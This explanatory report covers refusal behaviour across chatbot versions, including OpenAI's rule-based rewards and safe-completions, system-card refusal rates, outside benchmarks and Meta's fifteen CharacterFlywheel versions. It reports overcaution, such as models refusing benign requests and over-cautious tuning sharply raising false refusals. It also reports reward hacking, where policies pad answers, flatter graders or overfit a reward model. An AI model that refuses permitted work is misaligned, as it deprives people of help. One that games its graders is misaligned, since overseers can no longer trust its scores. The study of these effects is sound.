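The first row is the best case, in which the new version keeps every old refusal and adds others. In the last row, refusals by the two versions are unrelated, so testing both on the same prompts doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed. A tester who doesn't know how much the refusals will overlap can run a few hundred prompts to estimate D before deciding on the full number.

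The same reasoning applies to the 100 sensitive questions from 2023. GPT-4's fall from 21 direct answers to five is too large to put down to chance. GPT-3.5's rise from two to eight is less certain. If only six questions changed, all towards a direct answer, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If seven changed that way and one changed the other way, the probability is 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

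These numbers apply to each slice separately. A test with ten slices and 40 prompts in each has about enough prompts to detect the overall rise in the best case, but far too few to show which slices it occurred in. Testing many slices also produces false alarms. With 20 independent slices and a 5% risk in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. The tester can set a stricter threshold, or treat the first result as a lead and check it with new prompts from the same slice.

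When a test finds no change, the report should give the largest change the test could have missed. If the new version refuses none of 300 harmless prompts, its true rate of false refusals on such prompts could still be as high as 1%. For a chatbot that receives a million such requests a day, that would be 10,000 false refusals.

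## Refusals at OpenAI since 2024: written rules alongside preference labels

When a company changes what its chatbot should refuse, its old preference labels on that subject can become wrong, and replacing them is slow. The company has to rewrite the guidelines, explain them to labellers, check samples of their work and collect new comparisons before it can retrain the reward model. It may discover a mistake in the guidelines only after the chat model has finished training.

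*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes several such problems at OpenAI. When ranking answers to messages about self-harm, some labellers preferred those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. More seriously, the first model the team trained on human safety labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Labellers had rated four answers to each prompt, but for prompts that deserved an answer, only a third of the sets included a refusal with a low rating. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers, even though these safety comparisons made up only 1% of its training data. To repair the labels, the researchers replaced one answer in each of these sets with a refusal from a list of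 about 50.

A written description of the intended behaviour gives developers a target they can edit directly. OpenAI's Model Spec describes this behaviour in general terms, and the company has more detailed policies for particular subjects. OpenAI already tests its models against these documents with an automatic grader, which checks whether an answer is unsafe under them and whether the model complied with a harmless request. To use such a document in training, though, developers have to turn it into a score for each answer.

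### From a written policy to a reward

Mu and colleagues began with two documents. The first, a content policy, sorts requests into categories within four subjects: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The second, a behaviour policy, assigns each category one of three responses. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal is more personal. For example, when someone talks about self-harm, the model responds with empathy but does not provide methods. The third response is to comply with harmless requests on the same subjects, such as classifying a hateful text or summarising a historical event.

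The team then broke good and bad answers into propositions, yes-or-no statements such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request or values". Language models judged individual propositions more accurately than they rated an answer against a long policy. For each kind of response, rules use the propositions to sort answers into five classes, from ideal to containing disallowed content.

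A language model grades each answer. Given the prompt, the answer and one proposition, it outputs yes or no. The probability it assigns to "yes" serves as a numerical feature, as do the probabilities of the five classes. The researchers adjusted the grader's instructions until its outputs agreed well with their labels on 518 answers. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time, the next largest 74.8% and the smallest 43.8%.

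The total reward adds these features to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y)

Here r is the helpfulness score, each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the kind of response. To set the weights, the team had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the disallowed content. The loss for each pair is

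loss = max(0, 1 − [R(x, better) − R(x, worse)])

so the fitting adjusts the weights until the better answer leads by at least 1 point. With so few weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

One of the paper's examples of a request to refuse is "give me a malware program in C++". Suppose there are only three features, with weights of 1 for refusing, −1.5 for judgemental language and −2 for complying. All the numbers here are invented:

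| Answer | Refuses | Judgemental | Complies | Score from rules | Helpfulness score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief apology and refusal | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 1.13 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 | −0.44 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Working malware | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.97 | −1.94 | 1.50 | −0.44 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank the malware first. The total score correctly ranks the scolding refusal above the malware, but by only 0.30, which gives a loss of 0.70. Changing the weight for complying to −2.8 widens the gap to just over 1 and reduces the loss for that pair to zero. For "How can I kill a Python process?", the behaviour policy calls for an answer, so a different set of weights applies and refusing lowers the score.

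The method depends on putting each prompt in the right category, which OpenAI did automatically. Human labellers agreed with the label on 90% of the prompts marked for a hard refusal. On the other 10%, the rules rewarded a hard refusal that the labellers thought was wrong.

With rules, the developer in the earlier lock-picking example could move lock-picking to the "comply" category, generate new examples and refit the weights, instead of collecting three new batches of labels. The fitting uses the total reward, so the new weights can compensate for an old reward model that still favours refusals. The developer would still need to retrain the chat model.

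### How the rules compared with human labels

The team trained three versions of a model roughly the size of GPT-4. One learned only from helpfulness data, one also used the corrected human safety labels, and one also used the rules. Researchers who knew the policies well then judged answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. An automatic grader scored two more tests, one with 790 unsafe requests from real conversations and one with 198 of XSTest's safe prompts.

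| Training | Unsafe answers, human judges | False refusals, human judges | Unsafe answers to real unsafe requests | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| With human safety labels | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| With rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

The rules removed most of the false refusals that came with the human labels, but let more unsafe answers through. Mu and colleagues combined the human judges' two rates into a single score that gives both kinds of error equal importance. The rules scored highest, at 97.1, and the human labels scored lowest, at 91.7, below even the model with no safety data. If a developer counted an unsafe answer as five times as bad as a false refusal, the human labels would score slightly higher than the rules.

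The automatic results should also be treated with some caution because the grader used the same propositions in training and in these tests. A model that had learned to exploit a weakness in the grader would score well in both. This is less of a concern because the human judges found the same pattern.

The rules could also correct an existing reward model. In a smaller chat model, adding them to the reward model trained on human safety labels cut false refusals by 16 percentage points but raised unsafe answers by about 3 points. The team also added the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, which is what a company has after it changes its policy, and both false refusals and unsafe answers fell. According to the main text, false refusals fell by 10 points, but the columns in the appendix are inconsistent about which of the two measures improved that much.

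A larger share of requests the model should refuse still made it safer but also led to more false refusals, as Anthropic and Meta had found with preference labels. Small graders also caused more false refusals than large ones.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

These rules set the type of response each request should get, and the model is rewarded for giving it. This works badly when the same request could come from a hobbyist or a criminal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how OpenAI's o3 handled two versions of a question about setting off fireworks material from a distance, both asking for the same technical details. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused outright the one that sounded more suspicious.

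OpenAI changed both the policy and the training. For illicit behaviour, refusal used to depend on whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A user can therefore get a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions. The model should still decline if the user states an intention to cause harm.

In the first stage of training, a reasoning model receives a prompt, the relevant written policy, and an instruction to consult it. The model can answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline with a short reason and alternatives. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and uses the remaining examples for SFT, so the chat model learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

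Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of

r = h · s

where h is the answer's helpfulness and s is its safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes safe alternatives and a clear explanation of a refusal, as well as directly doing what the user asked.

Suppose a user asks which methods car thieves use most. A step-by-step guide might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so it gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 gets 0.1. A general overview with scores of 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6, so training favours the overview. Under refusal training, the bare refusal would have been the correct response if the request had counted as one to refuse.

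Multiplying the scores gives a severely unsafe answer a low reward, however helpful it is. But a mild violation can still increase the reward. If a few extra details raise the overview's helpfulness to 0.8 and lower its safety to 0.8, the reward rises to 0.64.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusal training and one with their new method, safe-completion. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, though those two differ in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

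In the matched pair, the new method made answers safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use requests, and by more than a point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious requests comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1 point and a reply with safety education 2. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3, by 9 points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

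The only regression in the matched pair was on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, where safe-completion training led to slightly more unsafe answers. Yuan and colleagues thought these extra failures were likely to be less severe, because unsafe answers were generally less harmful after this training. The pattern would be consistent with a reward that is sometimes higher for answers with mild violations, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

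People who had not seen OpenAI's policies also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the matched pair, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%, with the rest tied. OpenAI later used safe-completions in all the GPT-5 models, according to its system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model.

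### Graders with blind spots

Replacing labellers with a grader creates a new way for the chat model to earn rewards without improving. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias might be a preference for long answers or flattery. Unlike noise, which varies between judgements and tends to average out, bias always skews them in the same direction, so training can exploit it, much as it exploits a reward model's errors.

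Written rules can also reward the wrong thing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a model against lists of criteria. A grader with the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without them preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that an answer met by including something, so longer answers scored better. The trained model's answers were more complete but much less concise and somewhat less accurate. The model could satisfy some safety criteria by adding a stock line about seeing a healthcare provider, much as Anthropic's 2022 models recommended therapy.

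OpenAI's rules for refusals limit this kind of padding because they also penalise bad features, such as judgemental language, and call for brevity. Safe-completions may be more prone to padding, because if the reward favours constructive alternatives, a model could learn to attach the same list of lawful suggestions to every partial answer.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, hiding a random selection of the criteria at each training step so that the model can't rely on satisfying the same few every time. Hiding 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and answers improved according to a stronger judge not used in training. The experiments used medical and scientific questions, so the effect on refusals is still unknown. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers added criteria against tricks such as lengthy self-praise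 to fool the grader, but this only helps with tricks that someone has already noticed.

### What successive system cards report

System cards let readers follow refusals across releases, but the tests change too often for a single continuous record, so comparisons are safest within one card. Anthropic reports how often a model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. The figures below come from Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and from *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the card for Mythos Preview.

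| Card | Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Opus 4 | 97.27% | – |
| Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | – |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | – | 0.13% |
| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0.05% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Mythos Preview | Sonnet 4.6 | – | 0.41% |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

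Opus 4.5 refused more benign requests than the two earlier models, mainly on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. The figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from different system cards, and Anthropic introduced experimental sets of harder requests, both harmful and benign, between the two. The threefold rise in the table from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may partly reflect that change.

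Mythos Preview almost never refused a benign request but handled harmful ones less well than Opus 4.6. Nearly all of that decline came from questions about illegal and controlled substances, where it failed more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. Without this category, which Anthropic had only just added, the overall score would have barely changed.

OpenAI also added a harder set of tests, which it calls Production Benchmarks, because most models did so well on its older standard set. The new tests are made from difficult conversations with users, many of which earlier models handled poorly, so error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The main measure is the share of answers that are not unsafe, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

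In April 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave these scores beside those of three earlier models:

| Category | Range for three earlier models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.706–0.810 | 0.822 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.808–0.943 | 0.868 |
| Self-harm | 0.926–0.987 | 0.959 |
| Violence | 0.800–0.877 | 0.846 |
| Sexual content | 0.933–0.940 | 0.925 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.916–0.966 | 0.941 |

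OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 to be on a par with GPT-5.4 Thinking and found most of the declines statistically insignificant. When it investigated the score for hate, it found that the model had translated texts containing disallowed content, and OpenAI's policies permit such translations. The fault was in the test, and the model would have scored higher if it had refused to translate.

For other regressions, developers relied on changes outside the model's weights. GPT-5.5 Instant matched GPT-5.3 Instant in every category except gore and disallowed sexual content, and OpenAI added a further safeguard against graphic erotic content. In its June 2026 joint card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported worse responses in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely corrected these through the system prompt on its website and planned to address them in training for later models. Programmers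 using the model without that system prompt would not get the correction.

Sometimes one kind of error fell while the other rose. On cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic acknowledged that the newer model also refused more harmless ones. In longer conversations, Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, though in some sensitive situations its answers were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Results for Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, were mixed compared with Mythos 5.

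Comparisons between versions can also depend on the settings used in testing. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most use happens at that setting.

### Outside checks

Outside testers can put the same prompts to models from every company. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) provides a large set of prompts for this purpose. The team had a language model write harmful requests in ten categories and then rewrite each as five harmless ones that still looked suspicious. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,300 that at least three leading models had refused. Like XSTest, the benchmark also includes harmful prompts, 600 in all.

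In the early results, refusal rates changed a lot between versions of the same model. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% of the hard set in its March 2023 version, 38.4% in June 2023 and 12.7% in January 2024. The January 2024 version also refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. GPT-4o's rate on the hard set rose from 6.7% in its original version to 13.0% in August 2024. Across all 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89).

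The team chose the hard set partly from prompts that certain models had refused. Those models will almost inevitably have high refusal rates on it, a disadvantage later models don't have. Part of the newer models' apparent improvement therefore comes from how the team selected the prompts.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six more recent models in August 2026. Each model answered every prompt once, and an answer counted as a refusal only if two other models agreed it was one.

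| Model | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on OR-Bench's hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% |

XSTest no longer separates these models, but OR-Bench still does. The table includes only the models' own refusals. Anthropic also runs a classifier, a separate filter that can stop a request before or during the model's answer, and it blocked another 17.4% of the hard set for Opus 5. With those blocks included, users would have seen refusals on 23.6% of the prompts. New preference data for Opus 5 would not remove the filter's blocks.

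Jordan also found that searching for typical opening phrases was a poor way to count refusals. Across all the prompts in the study, this method gave GPT-5 mini a rate of 32.8% instead of 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. It gave Opus 5 a rate of 7.0% instead of 11.5%, because that model declined more conversationally. The method could therefore mistake a change of style between versions for a change in how often the model refuses.

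Filters also affect tests that aren't designed to measure refusals. *GlobeBench* (2026) measures how well models can simulate an environment in text. Fable 5 refused 80.2% of its items and Fable 5.1 refused 40.9%. Opus 5 refused 64.0% and Opus 5.5 refused 41.4%. In almost every case, the stated reason was a restriction on cybersecurity content. Fable 5.1's lower refusal rate is consistent with Anthropic's card for the model, which reports fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was more capable in cybersecurity, and expected to keep blocking some harmless uses.

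Refusals made Fable 5 look less capable in medicine than it was. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Those three models refused at most 0.4% of questions on the text benchmarks.

A company's low refusal rate may also be a poor guide to how often its model refuses people in a particular profession. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign ones. The test had only 12 benign prompts, each repeated five times, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Even so, a biologist would be refused far more often than Anthropic's refusal rates of under 1% suggest.

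Refusals sometimes disappear between versions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate an ethnonationalist pseudo-scientific claim.

GPT-5.1 Chat declined to give a rating in 9 of 40 attempts, while its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, gave one in all 20. If the two versions were equally likely to decline, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Refusals also varied with how the model was accessed. Opus 4.1 declined all 15 times on Anthropic's website but always gave a rating through the programming interface.

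*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, refused so often that the researchers left it out of their analysis. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 refused none of the questions, while Opus 5.5 refused every question in one group about decisions affecting the model itself. In a task about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first, so the wording seems to have mattered more than the subject. The researchers could not trace the cause because the safety filter returned a refusal code without a reason.

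## Meta's character chatbots, 2024 to 2025: fifteen versions under one process

In July 2024, Meta launched in the United States AI Studio, a service where people create chatbot characters and talk to them on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Meta's examples at launch included a chef's guide to local dining customs and a dog that offers affirmations (Meta, 2024). Creators choose a character's name, personality and tone, but Meta supplies the language model that writes the answers, so a new version of the model can change the behaviour of many characters at once.

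Meta produced fifteen versions of its character chatbot model between March 2024 and March 2025, seven before launch and eight after. Its engineers called the process CharacterFlywheel, and in March 2026 they published the fullest public record of a company repeatedly revising one chatbot. They built the model more for social conversation than for practical tasks, and trained it mainly for engagement, meaning how often and how much people talk to it.

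### From one version to the next

Meta began each cycle by sampling conversations from internal testing and, after the launch, from users. It ran safety classifiers over the conversations and removed details that could identify people.

Annotators then compared answers in two ways. For static data, they compared two answers to an existing conversation. For interactive data, they talked to the model themselves and chose between two answers at every turn. They mainly judged how engaging an answer was, but also marked answers that broke the character's instructions and edited some of them. Every time, they also checked whether an answer was a false refusal and whether it read like a template.

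Meta retrained its reward models on the new and old comparisons together. It used pointwise models, which score one answer at a time, and pairwise models, which compare two answers and predict which is better.

Meta trained the policy starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Much of the SFT data came from rejection sampling. For each prompt, Meta picked the most suitable of several candidate models, including 405-billion-parameter ones that it did not deploy, and kept the best answer only if its score passed a threshold. This keeps weak answers out of the training data, but a prompt that gets only weak answers adds no examples. Meta also included safety data, examples aimed at particular failures, and the original Llama 3.1 examples.

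The team then ran a short stage of DPO as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems. The preference pairs did not come from the current policy, which is usually a drawback of DPO, but this mattered little for such small fixes.

Most of the training for engagement happened during reinforcement learning. The team first used an online form of DPO, in which the current model writes the answers, and later switched to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates several answers to a prompt and rewards each relative to the others. The KL penalty measured distance from a running average of the policy's own checkpoints. Because this average moved with the policy, the penalty slowed change during training but did not tie the new version to the previous release.

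To avoid simulating whole conversations, Meta trained only the last answer in a fixed exchange, but the earlier turns still mattered. In one experiment, the team trained the same checkpoint on two sets of conversations, one from the latest model's traffic and the other from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on the newer set had 10.6% more activity per active user and a 1.6% gain in how regularly people used the characters. Earlier versions had written half of each older conversation, so that set probably trained the policy to continue exchanges it would no longer have. Earlier studies had shown the value of fresh answers, and this result suggests that a chatbot also needs fresh conversations, though it rests on a single comparison.

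The choice of prompts could also distort training. When the team selected conversations with the lowest average reward, it got four times too many romantic and role-playing ones, because these tended to be long and the reward model gave long conversations lower scores. Scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, so the team switched to prompts whose answers varied most in score. The rejection-sampling threshold also compares scores across prompts, so it could have screened out long conversations.

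Before releasing a new version, Meta ran standard benchmarks, checked how often its reward models preferred the new version's answers, and measured habits such as preachiness and emoji use. Until the launch, annotators also compared the new version with the old one in live conversations. Each conversation continued with a randomly chosen answer, regardless of which one the annotator preferred, so that neither model could steer it.

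The final check was a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. The team calculated the percentage gain, or lift, on two measures:

lift = 100 × (average in the test group / average in the control group − 1)

Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. Depth alone can mislead because it can rise when users leave. Suppose 50 people send 4 messages each and another 50 send 16, an average of 10. If a new version drives away 20 of the lighter users and nobody else changes, the average rises 15% to 11.5, even though total messages fall from 1,000 to 920. Of the two measures, only breadth would show the loss.

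### Reward models on old and new batches

The team directly measured how quickly a reward model goes out of date. It trained four pointwise models between September and December 2024, each on all the labels collected by then, and tested each on all four batches. The table gives their accuracy on static data, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
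|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| 18 October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| 18 November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| 29 December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The September model picked the preferred answer in 72.5% of comparisons from its own batch but in only 57.2% from the next, collected less than a month later. Its accuracy stayed near that level on later batches. It did worse on interactive data, scoring 0.608 on its own batch and 0.503, close to chance, on the October one.

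Retraining fixed this each time without much loss of accuracy on the older batches. The December model did slightly better on the September batch than the September model had. New labels did little to improve accuracy on older batches, so the team concluded that each batch contained rather distinct preferences.

The team credited the lack of conflict between batches to its labelling guidelines, which it deliberately changed as little as possible. This is plausible, since the labels in the lock-picking example conflicted only because the rule had changed. But every later model also trained on the old labels, so we would expect it to retain what it learned from them. Meta did not compare its results with those from a project whose guidelines had changed, so the table cannot show how much keeping the guidelines stable helped.

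Another experiment examined noise in the labels. Three annotators judged the same pairs from user traffic. When the team tested a pointwise reward model against the choice of one annotator picked at random, training appeared to make almost no difference, with accuracy of 59.01% before and 59.02% after. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 66.84% to 70.86%. Training on single, sometimes contradictory labels worked about as well as training on unanimous ones. A developer with a limited budget could therefore pay for repeated labels in the test set and use only single labels for training, at least for something as subjective as engagement.

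### Refusals, preachiness and emojis over fifteen versions

Meta tested each version for unwanted habits. It used a language model to judge refusals and tone, and simple rules to check for emojis. The figures below are percentages of answers. "Internal" and "user" refer to the source of the test prompts.

| Version | Release | False refusals, internal | False refusals, user | Preachy tone | Contains emoji |
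|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mar 2024 | 19.6 | – | – | 27.8 |
| 2 | Mar 2024 | 20.4 | – | – | 25.1 |
| 3 | Apr 2024 | 18.9 | – | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| 4 | May 2024 | 17.0 | – | 23.4 | 22.5 |
| 5 | Jun 2024 | 29.0 | – | 15.9 | 20.5 |
| 6 | Jul 2024 | 23.6 | – | 18.6 | 26.7 |
| 7 | Jul 2024 | 22.0 | – | – | 26.1 |
| 8 | Aug 2024 | 21.5 | – | – | 22.7 |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | 19.8 | 48.8 | – | 10.3 |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | 16.8 | 30.7 | – | 20.2 |
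| 11 | Oct 2024 | 17.7 | 28.5 | – | 15.9 |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | 15.5 | 26.5 | – | 16.7 |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | 19.1 | 19.3 | – | – |
| 14 | Feb 2025 | 13.0 | 14.9 | – | – |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | 14.6 | 20.4 | – | – |

The worst regression came in version 5, when false refusals on internal prompts jumped from 17% to 29%. Meta attributed this to over-cautious safety tuning. Its text reports a peak above 30% in versions 5 and 6, which does not match the table and may refer to a different set of prompts. The text also differs from the table on user prompts, reporting that false refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. Both show refusals rising sharply in mid-2024 and later falling.

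An overall rating would have hidden the jump. Annotators preferred version 5 to version 4 in 52% of comparisons, and the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 39.6% for version 4 to 44.1% for version 5. Version 5 was also much less preachy. But the share of answers that broke a character's instructions rose from 17.9% to 22.2%. This is partly the same fault, because refusing to discuss an acceptable topic counted as a violation.

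The team described its process as self-correcting, with regressions smoothed out within a few versions. But false refusals didn't fall back to their version 4 level until version 10, three and a half months after version 5. They rose again on user prompts in version 15, the last in the series. The corrections also depended on staff noticing bad numbers and changing the data.

Meta reported a 30.9% fall in preachy tone, which matches the change from version 3 to version 6, the last version with a figure in the table. A second measure, the share of answers free of preaching, rose from 76.3% in version 4 to 94.9% in version 11. Both measures relied on a language model's judgement. Between versions 5 and 6, the first showed more preaching and the second showed less, so at least one of them was unreliable for a change of that size.

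Emoji use is even harder to follow. According to the text, it spiked in versions 11 and 12 and fell after Meta changed its annotation guidelines and training data. But in the table, those two versions used fewer emojis than any of the first eight, and the emoji figures stop at version 12. Among the measures of style and refusals, only answer length and false refusals on internal prompts have figures for all fifteen versions. Meta added and dropped measures over time, which makes the long-term trends less certain.

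### Tracking stylistic artefacts

A reward model can learn to reward a surface habit because it happens to appear more often in good answers. Meta called such habits artefacts and tried to catch them in the data before they affected the policy. For each one, it defined a feature that a program can compute from an answer, such as the number of emojis or whether the text contains "I feel like". It then compared how common the feature was in the answers annotators chose and in those they rejected.

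Suppose 30% of chosen answers contain an emoji, compared with 20% of rejected ones. If the two answers in a pair are independent in this respect, only the chosen answer has an emoji in 24% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 14%. So when just one answer has an emoji, it is the chosen one 63% of the time. A reward model that learned only this pattern would add about 0.54 points for an emoji, which is enough to decide many close comparisons.

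Annotators may have preferred funnier answers, which may contain more emojis, so the gap does not prove that people dislike plain answers. Someone still has to decide whether to reward emoji use.

Meta made the same comparison between answers that rejection sampling had accepted and those it had discarded. This can reveal a habit that influences selection even if annotators did not prefer it. The team also measured the features after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to see at which stage a habit had grown.

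Correcting the reward model was not always enough. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The team attributes this to imitation: a policy copies the style of earlier turns in a conversation, so emojis in the training prompts carry over into new answers. That accounts for the remaining emojis, but less well for their number more than doubling. The reward model may have given higher scores to the excitable wording that tends to come with emojis.

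Meta also began to clean the prompts. Some phrases had become common in the model's answers, with "OMG" in 4.14% of them, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%. The team wrote a program to remove or reduce such phrases in the SFT examples and reinforcement learning prompts, and repetitive phrases fell by 60% in live traffic.

Another fault did come from the reward model, which favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. As a result, the chatbot often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. Meta collected extra preference pairs to correct the bias and added SFT and DPO examples based on real failures. The failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. On a separate measure, however, version 15 matched the language of Hindi users only 85.6% of the time.

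### Version 12 and the 65% limit

Version 12, from November 2024, is a case of overoptimisation in a live product. The reward model trained on user traffic scored its answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, the highest rate in the project. But users' engagement breadth barely changed, and depth fell by 2.9% (±2.7 points).

| Version | Win rate, internal reward model | Win rate, user reward model | Breadth lift | Depth lift |
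|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

A result from before the A/B test had warned of the problem. The reward model trained on internal traffic rated version 12 better in only 43.7% of comparisons, which contradicted the result from the reward model trained on user traffic. The team concluded that the policy had overfitted to that user traffic and was producing responses that the second model could not score reliably. A pairwise reward model trained on user traffic also failed to detect the fault, rating version 12 better in 66.8% of comparisons.

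Other checks gave little reason for concern. False refusals had fallen on both sets of prompts, and fewer answers were a single block of text. Meta published no human comparisons with the previous version after version 7, so we do not know whether annotators would have noticed the decline. In earlier rounds, win rates from human annotators had been much lower than those from the reward models. For version 4, the win rate was 57.4% according to the reward model but only 50.2% according to annotators.

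As a result, Meta now treats a large gap between the reward models as a sign of overfitting and tries to keep win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%.

The 65% limit has weak support in Meta's results. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on user traffic, yet they were among the most successful, and version 14 had the largest gain in breadth of any release. The team wrote that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14's win rate was 68.1%, and elsewhere the same account gives the limit as 70%. Version 12 was the only clear failure, so any cutoff between 68.1% and 70.7% would separate it from the rest.

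The gap between the reward models looks more useful. It was 27 points for version 12 and less than 11 for every other version after launch. But this pattern was also found after the fact and is based on one failure. Meta could test both rules by training several candidates against the same reward models, stopping them at win rates of 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, and giving each to a small group of users.

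Each version's win rate is measured against the version before it, so a habit could also grow a little in every release without any of them exceeding the 65% limit. The team lists better detection of reward hacking among its unsolved problems.

Not all of the successful versions owed their gains to preference training. Version 9 let users ask for images, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, equal to its total gain. In version 10, the model began to offer images unprompted, and Meta called this the main reason for the increase. Comparing reward-model scores with engagement across releases is therefore risky, since a new feature can raise engagement even when the conversation is no better.

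### Limited use of user signals

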